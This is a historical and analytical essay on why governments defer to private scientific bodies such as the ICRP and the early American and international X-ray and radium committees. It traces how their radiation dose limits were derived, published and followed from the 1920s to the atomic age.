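# How scientific bodies without a state mandate gain deference for their safety limits

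## What it means to defer to a body that cannot command

Private committees of scientists with no legal power wrote some of the world's most widely followed safety limits. The best known is the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), which recommends how much ionizing radiation (X-rays and radiation from radioactive materials) workers and the public should receive. Founded in 1928, it is now a British charity with headquarters in Ottawa and a community of about 350 experts, most of them volunteers. According to its *Governance* page, ICRP leaves regulations and codes of practice to national bodies. Yet legislation in most countries, by the same account, closely follows its recommendations, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards for governments, draws heavily on them.

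The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) has reason to overstate its own influence, but governments describe it similarly. Japan's Ministry of the Environment, in *Principles of Radiological Protection* (2013), notes that many countries review their radiation laws whenever the ICRP issues new recommendations. They are free not to, and US limits are looser than the ICRP's. The United States lets a worker receive 50 millisieverts a year (mSv, a unit of radiation dose weighted for harm to the body), according to a comparison by ORSIF, an advocacy group. The ICRP allows 50 mSv in a single year only if the yearly average is no more than 20.

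Many governments follow a charity that cannot punish them, which raises the question of why they defer to it. The same question now arises for the outside organizations that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities.

Deference means following a body's judgment because of who gave it, without being compelled to and without redoing the analysis. A hospital that obeys a radiation statute for fear of prosecution is not deferring to the scientists whose figure it uses. A ministry that recalculates the risk and gets the same number is agreeing with the scientists rather than deferring to them. A safety limit is a stated level of exposure, or of a dangerous capability, beyond which activity should stop or change.

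A body has a state mandate when a law or treaty gives it the power or duty to set limits. The ICRP has no such mandate, but governments help fund it. ICRP's *Annual Report 2024* names governments and industry among its financial supporters, and ICRP puts voluntary contributions at 79% of its regular income between 2016 and 2020, with the rest coming from publication royalties. The Charity Commission's *Financial history* of the organization shows income of about £690,000 and spending of about £731,500 in 2024. These sums are small, so the ICRP is plainly not buying compliance. But governments and companies that pay for recommendations may prefer ones they find acceptable. If they later follow a limit, that alone cannot show whether they did so out of respect for the experts or because the limit suited them.

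### Four forms of deference

Motives are hard to observe, but deference shows in behavior. One sign is voluntary compliance, as when a clinic installs shielding or a factory improves its ventilation because a committee recommended it, before any inspector can demand it. Dates are the best evidence, since compliance that came before the law cannot have resulted from it. However, a clinic that already kept exposures below the recommended level could endorse that level without changing its practices.

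Regulators may also copy the limit into binding rules. This form of deference is the easiest to document and to overcount. Clarke and Bines (2011), a former ICRP chair and a former British regulator, described how changes in ICRP recommendations passed into British regulation. They note that British rules came under a European directive on radiation safety, as did the rules of every other country in the European Union. Once the directive contained a figure, national governments had to respect it. Identical limits in many national laws may therefore reflect a single act of deference in Brussels rather than a separate one by each country.

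Courts and insurers can give a private limit force by treating it as the standard of care, the level of caution that a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have taken. An employer who exceeds the limit then risks losing a negligence suit or paying higher premiums, even if no statute mentions the committee that set it. But expert backing does not bind a judge. *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science* (Jasanoff, 1993) cites the 1987 US case *Public Citizen v. Young*, in which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had consulted a scientific panel to confirm that certain color additives posed only a negligible cancer risk. The court held, in effect, that the panel's advice made no difference, because the statute banned color additives that caused cancer in animals. The case challenged a regulator's decision, and a judge has more freedom to adopt a professional body's figure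 in a negligence suit, but it shows that a clear statute can override expert opinion.

The most demanding test of deference is whether people follow a limit when doing so is burdensome, because when it is easy they may follow it for convenience. On this test, the ICRP's record is less impressive than its reach suggests. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2012) examined what it had cost countries to adopt the ICRP's 1990 recommendations and found few monetary figures. Regulators in most countries thought the costs were modest or at least tolerable, and so did operators after some initial concerns. Long lead times and consultation helped. The agency also found that many of the people regulators consulted thought the recommendations made sense, so their acceptance was partly a result of persuasion rather than deference.

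### Estimating harm and accepting it

Anyone who follows a safety limit accepts an estimate of how much injury or disease a given exposure causes. They also accept a judgment about how much of that harm is tolerable, which no measurement can determine.

Suppose two committees agree that each unit of exposure to an industrial dust adds 2 deaths a year per 100,000 workers, in strict proportion. Each sets its limit by dividing the yearly risk of death it will accept by the added risk per unit. The committee that accepts one death a year per 10,000 workers sets its limit at 5 units, and the one that accepts one per 1,000 sets it at 50. Their limits differ tenfold because they accept different levels of risk. If new research found the dust twice as deadly, the limits would fall to 2.5 and 25, a smaller change than the difference between the committees.

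Even when a hazard has a true threshold, a level below which it does no harm, somebody has to decide whose threshold counts. Jasanoff recounts how an expert panel reviewed sulfites, a group of food preservatives, for the FDA and judged them safe at permitted doses for the general population but unpredictably dangerous for sensitive people, such as some asthmatics. Somebody must also decide which bodily changes count as harm. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and its science advisers spent years arguing over what "adverse health effect" meant while setting a limit for ozone in the air.

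The ICRP openly describes its system as resting on current science and on value judgments, which take account of ethics, societal expectations and practical experience. A radiation biologist knows more than a health minister about how dose relates to cancer, but it is doubtful that the biologist also knows better how many cancers a country should tolerate. A minister who adopts the biologist's limit accepts the biologist's judgment on both questions. An explanation of deference therefore has to account for why ministers defer on the value judgment as well as on the science.

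### Experts under uncertainty: Haas

The most influential account comes from political science. In *Introduction*, which opened a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, Peter Haas (1992) asked why governments with different interests sometimes converge on the same policy. He credited epistemic communities, which are networks of professionals with recognized expertise in a domain and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge in it. Members share values that give them a reason to act, causal beliefs, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project they believe will improve human welfare.

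An epistemic community is narrower than a profession. Economists as a whole do not meet this definition, though Keynesians might. It also differs from an interest group. According to Haas, members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if evidence undermined their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would carry on.

In Haas's account, deference begins with uncertainty. Leaders facing an unfamiliar technical problem may not know which policy serves their own interests, let alone their country's. Often they seek advice only after a crisis or shock disrupts their habits. The experts they consult explain causes and likely consequences, rule out some options as unworkable, and may change how the leaders understand their interests. If members of this expert community then gain posts in ministries and international secretariats, their views become routine, and deference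 can outlast the shock that prompted it. Deference to a limit that has survived for decades therefore need not reflect uncertainty today.

Haas thought leaders might listen to experts out of humility, but also to justify a policy they had already chosen or to have someone share the blame if it failed. One of the two bodies of theory behind the special issue holds that leaders defer only to advice that serves their existing ends, and Haas left room for this view. He added that experts invited for political reasons sometimes move policy in directions that the leaders who invited them did not foresee.

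On this view, deference should fail when experts disagree. Haas wrote that when evidence is ambiguous and specialists form rival camps, political considerations have tended to settle the matter more than technical ones. The distribution of power among states also limits what experts can achieve. A study of postwar economic planning in the same journal issue found that expert agreement had influence only in areas removed from political conflict. Deference also does not show that the experts are right. Haas treated their consensus as accepted belief, which may become more accurate over time but is not guaranteed to be true.

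The theory is well known, but the evidence for it is thin. Mai'a Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that the idea had developed little since 1992 and that most research on it had focused narrowly on groups of scientists, using single cases. Such cases can show how experts came to be heard, but they provide little evidence of how often similar groups were ignored.

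### Authority that private bodies create for themselves: Green

Jessica Green started from what states can agree on, whereas Haas started from what leaders do not know. Her book on environmental politics, *Rethinking Private Authority* (2014), and a summary of it, *Private Rules, Public Goods* (2014), distinguish two kinds of private authority. Authority is delegated when states hand it to a private body, and entrepreneurial when a private body writes its own rules and then wins adopters.

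The climate regime includes private authority both with and without delegation from governments. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, which let rich countries earn credit for emission cuts elsewhere, governments delegated the monitoring of projects to private firms. Two non-governmental organizations created the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a method for companies to count their emissions, without a government mandate, and it became the leading standard for corporate emissions accounts. In a random sample of 152 environmental treaties from 1902 to 2002, Green found that delegation was persistent but limited, and that states kept careful control of the bodies they delegated to.

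Green argues that delegation occurs when powerful states agree and a strong central institution, usually an international organization, can supervise the private agent. Entrepreneurial authority is more likely when powerful states disagree and the central institution is weak or absent. Private rules can then fill the gap, especially if adopting them brings benefits such as a better reputation. *A Theory of Private Authority*, a chapter of Green's book, describes expertise as a key source of legitimacy and therefore of adopters' consent.

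The ICRP is an entrepreneurial authority, since a congress of radiologists set it up without a mandate from any state. But Green's theory fits it imperfectly, because the theory explains how private authority emerges, and the harder question about the ICRP is why its authority lasted. Once governments had founded the IAEA, they had a central institution that could have written radiation limits from scratch or hired an agent to do so. Instead, the IAEA built on recommendations the ICRP was already publishing. Haas's point about routine explains this better than a gap in public regulation does.

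Green's category also covers more than deference. She includes rules that spread through pressure, such as the sustainability standards that suppliers must meet to keep Walmart as a customer. Those suppliers comply because Walmart is a powerful buyer, whether or not they trust its expertise.

### Where advisers draw the line: Jasanoff

Haas and Green treat expertise as something a body has and others recognize. Jasanoff, a scholar of science, law and policy, asked how advisers come to look like experts when their questions mix fact with judgment. In *Judgment Under Siege* (2005), she argued that risk assessments typically have no single outcome that everyone accepts as correct. Somebody must therefore decide which parts of a question count as science, and so belong to the scientists, and which count as policy. Her central claim, restated in *Expertise and Regulatory Science*, is that advisers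 and officials create this boundary as they give and take advice, rather than finding it already there.

The EPA gained scientific standing for judgments it could hardly have defended as its own because an independent scientific body had made them. According to Jasanoff (1992), in *Science, Politics, and the Renegotiation of Expertise at EPA*, the agency's own estimates of cancer risk drew constant accusations of political bias in the 1970s and 1980s, and it turned to outside scientists. In 1990 a committee of 45 experts, most of them scientists, ranked environmental problems by risk. The committee conceded in its report that subjective values would always influence such rankings, but much of the public response still treated the result as a scientific reassessment.

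Jasanoff's 1993 comparison of four US reviews shows how advisory panels can win or lose deference. The sulfite panel first proposed warning labels. After a public meeting with consumer groups, industry and researchers, it instead recommended a ban on some uses, notably on fresh produce in salad bars, and the FDA's partial ban met no serious opposition. In the review of Alar, a chemical that growers used on plants, EPA staff found a significant cancer risk, but an advisory panel, acting more or less as a judge of the staff's work, rejected the animal studies behind that finding. Environmentalists suspected the panel of siding with industry. When an environmental group published its own alarming estimate, based partly on studies the panel had dismissed, the public gave it more weight than the official one, and the manufacturer withdrew the product.

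By this reasoning, a body should gain deference if it is visibly separate from politics but in practice works through the mixed questions with the people affected. It should lose deference when an adversarial setting lets opponents pick apart its assumptions, or when it looks captured. Isolating the scientists completely does not solve the problem. An FDA panel on the sweetener aspartame, which acted as a kind of science court, asked for more tests, but the agency approved the product without them. *COVID-19 and the Paradox of Scientific Advice* (2021) identifies the same problem in pandemic committees, which must make value judgments to be useful but, by making them, endanger the neutrality that gives them authority.

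Four cases are a small sample. In the Alar dispute, the manufacturer's later tests apparently confirmed the cancer finding, so the panel may have lost the public's trust partly because it seemed wrong. All four bodies also advised agencies that already had legal mandates. The ICRP is harder for the theory to explain, because it states publicly that its system involves value judgments, yet most governments follow its recommendations. Perhaps deference had become routine, in Haas's sense, before anyone thought to look for those judgments. It may also be that few people who use a table of dose limits ever read the reasoning behind it.

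## The X-ray and radium committees, 1921 to 1941

Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895, and within a year doctors in many countries were using them for diagnosis and treatment. Operators suffered burns, dermatitis, hair loss, eye damage and skin cancers. By the 1930s, a monument in Hamburg honored the dead as X-ray and radium martyrs of all nations. Professional societies had already begun to issue safety advice. According to the Institute of Medicine's *History of Radiation Regulation in Medicine* (1996), the German Roentgen Society cited the deaths of radiologists when it published its first guidelines in 1913, and British recommendations followed in 1915.

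In 1921 the new British X-Ray and Radium Protection Committee issued the report that became the model for the first international rules. Nobody could yet say with any precision how much radiation was too much, so the committee recommended maximum working hours, minimum leisure time and suitable rooms. That year the National Physical Laboratory, the British government's measurement laboratory, began a voluntary program to inspect X-ray equipment. Private committees continued to write the advice for decades, with state laboratories supplying the instruments.

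Radiologists wanted rules partly to save their own specialty. Lauriston Taylor was the physicist who led American work on radiation standards for half a century. In his memoir-history, *X-Ray Measurements and Protection 1913-1964* (National Bureau of Standards, 1981), he wrote that radiologists turned to protection almost in desperation, because they might have to abandon X-rays if they could not control them. George Pfahler, who urged American radiologists to draw up rules, also wanted every radiologist to have legal protection and protection from insurance companies. Malone, in *X-rays for medical imaging* (2020), calls the first international recommendations "advocacy on behalf of a specialist group".

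That description is fair, but the radiologists who wrote the rules also had an unusual self-interest in making them strict enough. They worked beside the machines, and a rule that was too lax would have injured them and their assistants first. Patients had less reason for confidence in the rules. The early committees asked for filters and timers to spare patients needless exposure, but the detailed rules on hours, holidays and blood tests were for staff.

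### A unit before a limit

In the early 1920s, doctors usually measured X-rays by the erythema dose, the amount that would redden human skin. One definition required a faint reddening or bronzing, within ten to twenty days, in 80% of the people treated. Another referred to a pronounced reddening on a young blonde. The result varied with the patient's age and complexion, the penetrating power of the rays, and even the observer's color vision.

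A unit that varies between hospitals cannot support a common limit. Suppose a committee tells hospitals to keep each worker below one hundredth of the erythema dose, the amount of radiation that reddens skin, per month. If one hospital's estimate of that dose is twice another's, its staff may receive twice as much radiation while both hospitals obey the rule. It was also impossible to pool their records to learn which exposures had been harmless, because the same number stood for different amounts of radiation.

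The first International Congress of Radiology, in London in 1925, took up this problem before it took up protection. Taylor (1958) recalled in *History of the International Commission on Radiological Units and Measurements (ICRU)* that several units were in use in different countries and none had international acceptance. The congress set up a committee on units, which adopted the roentgen (r) at the next congress, in Stockholm in 1928. One roentgen was the quantity of X-rays that produced one electrostatic unit of charge in a cubic centimeter of air at 0°C and normal atmospheric pressure. An electrical instrument could measure it, so the measurement no longer depended on the patient's complexion.

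Laboratories in different countries still had to get the same reading from the same written definition. In 1928 the German physicist H. Behnken carried a portable measuring chamber between national laboratories to compare their standards. Taylor repeated the comparison in 1931 with a more fundamental instrument, and in June of that year he and Walter Binks made the first comparison of the American and British standards at the National Physical Laboratory. According to Taylor, there was no substantial agreement on the basic characteristics of the standards until then. In 1934 the units committee asked that recognized laboratories regularly check the meters used in clinics, so that a hospital's reading could be traced to a national standard.

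The roentgen measured the effect of X-rays on air, not on people, so experts could agree on the unit without agreeing on how much exposure was dangerous. But working with the unit gave a small group of physicists at national laboratories a skill that radiologists needed and did not have. Members of Haas's epistemic communities already share standards for judging evidence, whereas the radiation physicists first had to develop theirs by carrying instruments from one country to another.

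### Seven members and one day a congress

The Stockholm congress also created the International X-ray and Radium Protection Committee, which became the ICRP in 1950. Only two of its seven members were physicians, according to the ICRP's own history in Publication 109, although a medical congress had set it up. George Kaye, of the National Physical Laboratory, and Stanley Melville served as secretaries, and ICRP's *Key Figures* credits Kaye with fundamental contributions to the whole system of protection. Taylor, then 26, came from the US Bureau of Standards, the American counterpart of Kaye's laboratory.

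The committee was deliberately small, with seven members, few enough to agree on a text. Its sister committee on units took two delegates from every country that attended the congress, and about forty people came to the Stockholm meeting. Taylor complained that eight or ten of them did the work while the rest produced an enormous amount of useless discussion.

They had little time to do more, because the protection committee met for only one day at each of the congresses in Paris (1931), Zurich (1934) and Chicago (1937). It also depended on the congresses for its funds. In the early years, according to the ICRP's list of its officers, the host country supplied a chairman who served only during the congress, so the secretary provided continuity. A few people who already knew one another could therefore shape most of the committee's recommendations by letter.

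In 1928 the committee adopted the British rules almost unchanged and published them in English, French and German as 41 paragraphs on three and a half pages. Radiation workers were to work no more than seven hours a day and five days a week, spend their free days outdoors as far as possible, and take at least a month's holiday a year. Other paragraphs dealt with lead shielding and ventilation. The rules set no dose limit. The same congress had adopted a unit for measuring radiation, but the committee was not yet ready to use it to set a limit.

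The members exerted influence mainly by asking each country to organize its own protection program. Kaye and Melville suggested that Taylor form an American committee, and in 1929 he formed the Advisory Committee on X-ray and Radium Protection, which later became the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements (NCRP). The first American handbook, the Bureau of Standards' *X-Ray Protection* (1931), lists eight members: Taylor, two from each of the two radiological societies, one from the American Medical Association, and two from companies that made X-ray equipment. The manufacturers chose their representatives by ballot, and one of them was William Coolidge of General Electric's research laboratory.

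Taylor's route to this position shows how few experts there were. *Lauriston Taylor* (Dimitrokali and Rentetzi, 2025) recounts from his unpublished autobiography that American radiologists had begun to press the Bureau for an X-ray standards program in about 1925. Taylor joined the laboratory in 1927, at the age of 25, expecting to work on spectroscopy. The head of the X-ray program left within a week, and the head of the section left about two weeks later. This left Taylor in charge of measuring doses, with little experience in the field and poor equipment. He intended to stay only until the Bureau found someone more qualified, but he stayed for 37 years.

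### From reddened skin to 0.2 roentgen a day

The calculation behind the first dose limits is older than the roentgen unit. The physicist Arthur Mutscheller published it in 1925 in *Physical standards of protection against roentgen-ray dangers*. To work out how thick a protective shield should be, he needed a tolerance dose, meaning the exposure that a healthy worker could bear for years without injury.

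Mutscheller estimated how much radiation reached the staff of several X-ray installations that he considered well run. Because the staff seemed unharmed, he concluded that an operator would be safe with no more than one hundredth of the skin-reddening dose every 30 days. In the same year Rolf Sievert, a Swedish physicist who would become a founding member of the international committee, proposed a limit of one tenth of the reddening dose per year, nearly the same as the twelve hundredths per year that Mutscheller's limit allowed.

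Once the roentgen existed, others could convert this fraction into a daily figure. Estimates of the skin-reddening dose varied with the type of X-rays, but a common value was about 600 r:

600 r ÷ 100 = 6 r per month

6 r ÷ 30 days = 0.2 r per day

The result is less certain than it looks. It falls to 0.17 if the reddening dose is 500 r, or rises to 0.24 if a month has 25 working days. These differences matter less than the weakness of the original observation. Mutscheller had looked at a few workplaces over a limited time, and workers who had fallen ill might already have left. Cancers caused by radiation can take decades to appear, so the lack of visible injury among current staff was poor evidence that they would stay well. There was also no particular reason to expect that dividing the dose that reddens skin in a fortnight by some round number would predict what years of lower exposure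 do to blood or bone. Sievert's agreement adds little support, because he scaled down from the same effect.

The international committee adopted the figure in Zurich in 1934. Its members wrote that the evidence "appears to suggest" that a person in normal health could tolerate about 0.2 r of X-rays a day under satisfactory working conditions. They gave no equivalent for the gamma rays from radium. In 1937 the units committee redefined the roentgen to cover gamma rays too, and at the same congress the protection committee extended its tolerance dose to them, so the unit again came before the limit, or at least alongside it.

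The 1934 limit of 0.2 r a day adds up to 50 r a year for someone working five days a week for 50 weeks. One roentgen of X-rays to the whole body corresponds very roughly to 10 mSv, so the limit allowed about 500 mSv a year, 25 times the average yearly limit the ICRP now recommends for workers. The conversion is rough because the roentgen measures an effect in air, while the dose to an organ depends on its depth and on the type of ray, but no reasonable adjustment would make the two limits equal.

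### The American figure

The American committee settled on half as much. The Bureau of Standards' *Radium Protection for Amounts up to 300 Milligrams*, issued in March 1934, before the Zurich congress, gives 0.1 r a day as safe for the whole body. It also gives 5 r a day for the fingers, which over a working year is roughly 25 times the hand limit the ICRP recommends today. Both numbers appear in a note beneath a rule about how close radium workers may come to patients. The committee added that radium doses were not easy to calculate and that "too great reliance is not to be put on the above figures".

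The American limit of 0.1 r per day was already in the handbook of March 1934. Later accounts sometimes present it as a deliberate tightening of the international limit. The Institute of Medicine, for example, mistakenly says the Americans reduced 0.2 r to 0.1 r in 1936. The committee added the limit to its rules for X-rays that year. The National Bureau of Standards' *X-Ray Protection* (1936) tells hospitals with machines above 225,000 volts to shield operators so that they receive less than the "tolerance dose (0.1 r per day)". The committee admitted in the same section that it lacked exact information about protection at such voltages and asked readers for any they had.

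The two committees drew on the same limited evidence, and the difference between their figures probably came more from rounding and measurement methods than from any disagreement about injury. *Radiation Standards Setting Organizations and Their Roles*, a later American account, specifies that the US figure referred to radiation measured in air. A meter on a person's skin also picks up rays that the body scatters back, so it gives a higher reading for the same beam. The units committee began to insist on this distinction only in 1934. A twofold gap would need explaining today, but in the 1930s it was well within the uncertainty of the subject.

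By 1938 the Americans had some experience of their own to cite. The National Bureau of Standards' *Radium Protection* (1938) includes a chart showing how far a worker should stay from a given quantity of radium behind a given thickness of lead. The committee reported that technicians at Memorial Hospital in New York had worked safely under those conditions for several years. The chart implied an exposure of about 0.1 r a day, which the committee noted was within the range generally accepted for X-ray workers.

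This was better evidence than Mutscheller's because it concerned people who had handled radium for years under known conditions. But it came from one hospital, and Gioacchino Failla, a physicist there, was among the five committee members who revised the handbook. Agreement with the X-ray figure also added little support, because that figure had never been independently tested. A few pages later, the members conceded that the effects of continued exposure to low intensities "are not well known". Much of their advice came from practical judgment. They wanted technicians to take at least four weeks' vacation and spend it outdoors, and they advised against hiring anyone with dirty nails because they thought such a person was likely to be careless with his hands.

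### A tenth of a microgram

A limit on radiation from outside the body did not protect people who had swallowed radium. During and after the First World War, factories employed women to paint watch and instrument dials with a luminous mixture of radium and zinc sulfide. Many of them shaped the brush between their lips to get a fine point, and swallowed some of the paint. The body stores some of the radium it absorbs in the skeleton, as it does calcium, and the radium stays there almost indefinitely. Years later, dial painters developed anemia, crumbling bone and bone cancer, and some died.

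The limit that followed first appeared in the National Bureau of Standards' *Safe Handling of Radioactive Luminous Compound* (1941). It advised that nobody with more than 0.1 microgram of radium in the body should work as a dial painter, and that anyone who reached that amount should change occupation at once. As with X-rays, a method of measurement made the limit possible. Radium decays into radon, a gas that a person breathes out. A specialist could estimate the radium in a worker's bones, long before symptoms appeared, by testing the worker's breath after at least 12 hours away from the paint.

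The reasoning was simpler than Mutscheller's. Investigators knew of serious harm at body burdens as low as about 1.2 micrograms, and dividing by roughly ten as a margin of safety gives 0.1. The committee also described deposits of 12 to 100 micrograms that had damaged the skeleton and then the blood, but the few cases near the bottom of the range were decisive. Robley Evans, a physicist from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who sat on the committee, later recalled that it had measurements for 27 people. The 20 who had 1.2 micrograms or more were injured, and the seven who had less than half a microgram were not. He also recalled proposing a level at which the members would feel comfortable if their own wives or daughters were the workers.

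This was better evidence than the X-ray committees had, because it compared injured and uninjured people whose exposure had been measured. But seven healthy people are too few to rule out a risk of, say, one in twenty, and bone cancer can take many years to develop. Evans's question about wives and daughters also had no scientific answer, because it was about what risk the members would accept for someone they cared about. A later American estimate, given in *Radiation Standards Setting Organizations and Their Roles*, is that 0.1 microgram of radium gives the skeleton an average dose of about 300 mSv a year.

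The same account credits the limit to Taylor's committee and dates it to 1940. The handbook of May 1941 names a different group of nine, under Leon Curtiss, the Bureau's radium specialist. Only Curtiss and Failla had also served on Taylor's committee. The other members included Harrison Martland, a New Jersey medical examiner who had investigated the dial painters' deaths, and officials from the Navy and the Department of Labor. The painters had no direct representative, but two radium companies were represented, including the U.S. Radium Corporation, which former dial painters had sued in the 1920s.

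The industry had asked for the handbook. Orders for luminous markings on military equipment were rising, and companies that were opening new plants and hiring inexperienced workers wanted an agreed set of safe methods. A firm with this history also had an obvious use for an official document it could claim to have followed. Curtiss's committee assured employers that they could protect workers without reducing output, but it also held that none of the existing methods of applying the powder dry was safe and recommended that no plant permit them. It warned that the tolerances for radium, radon and gamma rays were known only from conditions in which one hazard was present. Because dial painters faced all three together, the committee advised employers to keep well below each tolerance.

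### What the Bureau's name added

Taylor's committee was a private body whose recommendations nobody could enforce, but the Bureau of Standards (the National Bureau of Standards from 1934) published them as numbered handbooks under the heading of the Department of Commerce. The Government Printing Office sold them for five or ten cents. The government's catalogue lists the Bureau as the author of the 1934 radium handbook and mentions the committee only in a note on who prepared it. A hospital administrator could easily have mistaken one of these handbooks for a regulation. The wording made this more likely, because the committee used "shall" for what it considered necessary and "should" for what it advised.

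The arrangement gave the committee printing, distribution and a permanent address. Its members did not expect the committee to last, and in the first handbook they asked the Bureau to make any future changes after consulting the proper committees. The arrangement also gave the radiological societies a neutral place to work together. Dimitrokali and Rentetzi quote Elaine Hallmark's judgment that American groups worked through the Bureau because of Taylor's leadership and because it had the only US laboratory focused on radiation standards, free of political and economic ties to any one society. The Bureau had also measured nearly all the radium offered for sale in the country since 1913, so radium owners had probably relied on its work already.

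That reputation was for measurement. In the preface to the 1938 handbook, Lyman Briggs, the Bureau's director, wrote that the biological effects of radiation fell outside its field, so it had turned to the advisory committee. The Bureau was therefore putting its name to advice it could not judge. Readers who trusted it to define the roentgen had no equivalent reason to trust it on how many roentgens a technician could tolerate, and even less on how much risk a technician should accept, but the handbooks made these questions hard to separate. In Jasanoff's account, the EPA borrowed standing from independent scientists. In the 1930s, independent scientists also borrowed standing from a government agency.

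The state was not secretly in charge of the committee. The societies and the manufacturers chose their own members, and Briggs thanked the committee for recommendations that he presented as theirs. But Taylor drew a government salary while he chaired the private committee and represented the United States on the international one. He saw no conflict between these roles. The committee still had no state mandate, because Congress had given neither Taylor nor the Bureau any power to set limits on exposure. The government did provide a laboratory, a printer and a respected name, and a private body without these would have found it much harder to be heard.

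### Who chooses the members

Government support became a threat to the international committee in 1934. The Swiss hosts of the Zurich congress insisted that four of the committee's eleven participants be Swiss. A year after Hitler took power, the German authorities replaced the Jewish member from Germany. According to Publication 109, the committee responded with new rules that gave it full control over its future membership.

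Extra seats for the host would have made the committee's advice depend partly on where the congress met. The German replacement was worse because it made a scientist's place conditional on his government's racial policy. If the committee had let governments appoint and remove members, its recommendations would have become a negotiated position among states, and a ministry in one country would have had good reason to discount the votes of another's appointees. The sister committee on units kept taking delegates from every country and did not reorganize around individual technical ability until 1950.

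Because the committee picked its own members, it could keep out critics as well as political appointees. From 1934 its members judged whether newcomers who might challenge their judgments were expert enough to join. This did little visible harm in the 1930s, because so few people knew the subject that almost any selection would have produced the same names. The committee was also not fully independent, since it still met under the congress's authority and on its money, and until 1950 its chairman held office only for the duration of the congress.

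### Did hospitals comply?

Following these rules was expensive. The American committee called for X-ray rooms lined with sheet lead, from 1 millimeter thick for 75,000-volt machines to 9 millimeters for 300,000-volt machines. It also called for yearly inspections, a blood count for each worker every two months, and at least four weeks of vacation. Widespread compliance with such demands when no regulator enforced them would be strong evidence of deference.

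The surviving evidence is mostly about circulation. By March 1934 about 2,500 copies of the first handbook had reached readers, a thousand of them through the American Roentgen Ray Society, and two radiology journals had reprinted the text. The Bureau took the demand as a sign that the work had been worthwhile. The demand does show that radiologists wanted the advice, but not that they followed it by, for example, buying lead shielding. The voluntary inspections in Britain from 1921, and by the Bureau from 1927, would be more informative if there were figures for how many hospitals asked for a visit and what the inspectors found. Even then, the hospitals that volunteered were likely to be the careful ones.

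Most hospitals could not have known whether they complied with the dose limits. The handbooks recommended a cheap test in which workers carried dental X-ray film for two or three weeks and the hospital then checked how much it had darkened. In 1938 the American committee called such tests "not very satisfactory". Film carried by radium workers always darkened somewhat, and a close estimate of the dose required elaborate experiments. Hospitals could more easily check the thickness of their lead, the distance between a technician and the radium, and the length of the working day. They applied the tolerance dose mainly by following rules of this kind, which the committees had derived from it or had recommended before it existed.

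Changes in equipment probably explain some of the compliance with the recommendations. The American rules required manufacturers to mark protective materials with their equivalent thickness of lead, and from 1936 the committee urged hospitals to choose X-ray tubes with built-in protection for all new installations. Two manufacturers' representatives had helped write those rules. A hospital that replaced an old machine with a shielded one came closer to meeting the recommendations, even if no one there had read them.

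There are also signs that workers neglected precautions. Malone writes that some radium workers in the 1920s ignored the warning signs and went on using radium indiscriminately. Briggs observed in 1938 that workers were often tempted to skip routine precautions because the injury did not show immediately. Memorial Hospital is the clearest case of good practice, but not of deference, because the committee took its chart from what the hospital's technicians were already doing.

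The dial-painting plants offer the best evidence that behavior changed. In his preface to the 1941 handbook, Briggs wrote that no new injuries had been found among the workers in recent years, and credited protective measures adopted after investigations of the early poisonings. The claim was somewhat premature, because radium injuries take years to appear. The plants had also made these changes after deaths, official inquiries and lawsuits, before there was a limit of 0.1 microgram to follow.

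## Radiation committees in the atomic age, 1942 to 1964

The American committee had written its limits for hospitals and radium workshops, but in 1942 they became working rules for the Manhattan Project, the secret program to build an atomic bomb. The project's Health Division, under the radiologist Robert Stone, had to protect far more people than had ever worked with X-rays and radium, some of them from radioactive substances nobody had handled before. According to *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), Stone's staff adopted the committee's limit of 0.1 roentgen (r) a day for radiation from outside the body and aimed for no exposure at all from radioactive material inside it.

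The project had its own doctors and could give its workers orders, so it did not need a private committee's permission. But it needed a limit at once, and only one American figure was available. Its medical officers also worried about lawsuits, and a limit that outside experts had published before the war would have been easier to defend in court than one the army had invented. Stone's division did its own research on radiation injury, but it had no time to work out a better figure, so it used the committee's, which is a weaker kind of deference than trusting the committee to be right.

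Mazuzan and Walker consider the Manhattan Project's safety record remarkable for such a rushed program, although accidents in August 1945 and May 1946 each killed a researcher. Both were historians at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which inherited the government's responsibility for nuclear safety, but they write that the agency put no restrictions on their work.

### A private committee and a powerful agency

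In December 1946 Taylor's committee re-formed itself as the National Committee on Radiation Protection (NCRP), with 26 members and subcommittees for particular hazards. A few weeks later the new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over the bomb program from the army. Congress had given the AEC a monopoly on fissionable material and the plants that produced it, and the AEC's first duty was to make weapons. Any limit the NCRP wrote would affect how the AEC ran those plants and what they cost.

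The National Committee on Radiation Protection (NCRP) gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) seats on its main committee. The NCRP's September 1954 handbook, *Permissible Dose From External Sources of Ionizing Radiation*, lists 21 people on that committee. Nine represented federal agencies: two each from the AEC, the Public Health Service and the National Bureau of Standards, and one each from the Army, Navy and Air Force. This count understates the overlap, because Stone now represented a radiological society and Shields Warren, the AEC's first director of biology and medicine, sat as a member at large. Electrical equipment manufacturers had a seat, but no labor union did.

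In 1960 Taylor made a wider count that included the subcommittees and found that about one member in six was a government employee. This share is less reassuring than it seems, because it does not include scientists who worked for the companies that ran the AEC's laboratories and plants.

The AEC also helped pay for members' travel, and in return it wanted access to the NCRP's unpublished work. When it learned that the committee might lower its limit for workers, it pressed for the new figure early, and the committee provided it even though some members were reluctant. In February 1947 the AEC asked to check a new edition of the NCRP's X-ray handbook for secrets before publication. The committee refused, saying it would submit material that the AEC had a legal duty to protect, but that X-ray machines were outside the agency's jurisdiction. The AEC accepted the argument.

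Taylor never thought his government and private roles conflicted, but Dimitrokali and Rentetzi find that he and other experts moved so easily between the two that the boundary often blurred. Taylor took part in Project Gabriel, a secret AEC study of fallout from nuclear war, but left his part in it out of his long documentary history of the committees. The Americans and the British also measured doses differently. Gilbert Whittemore, who wrote a 1986 Harvard dissertation on the NCRP, described the way they settled this as a tactful compromise that preserved the appearance of unanimity, so the agreement that outsiders might take as a sign of settled science was partly a matter of courtesy.

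None of this shows that the AEC dictated a limit, and the quarrel over the X-ray handbook suggests that it could not. It probably had little need to, because many members had inside knowledge of the weapons program and shared the assumption of those who ran it that work with radiation should go ahead.

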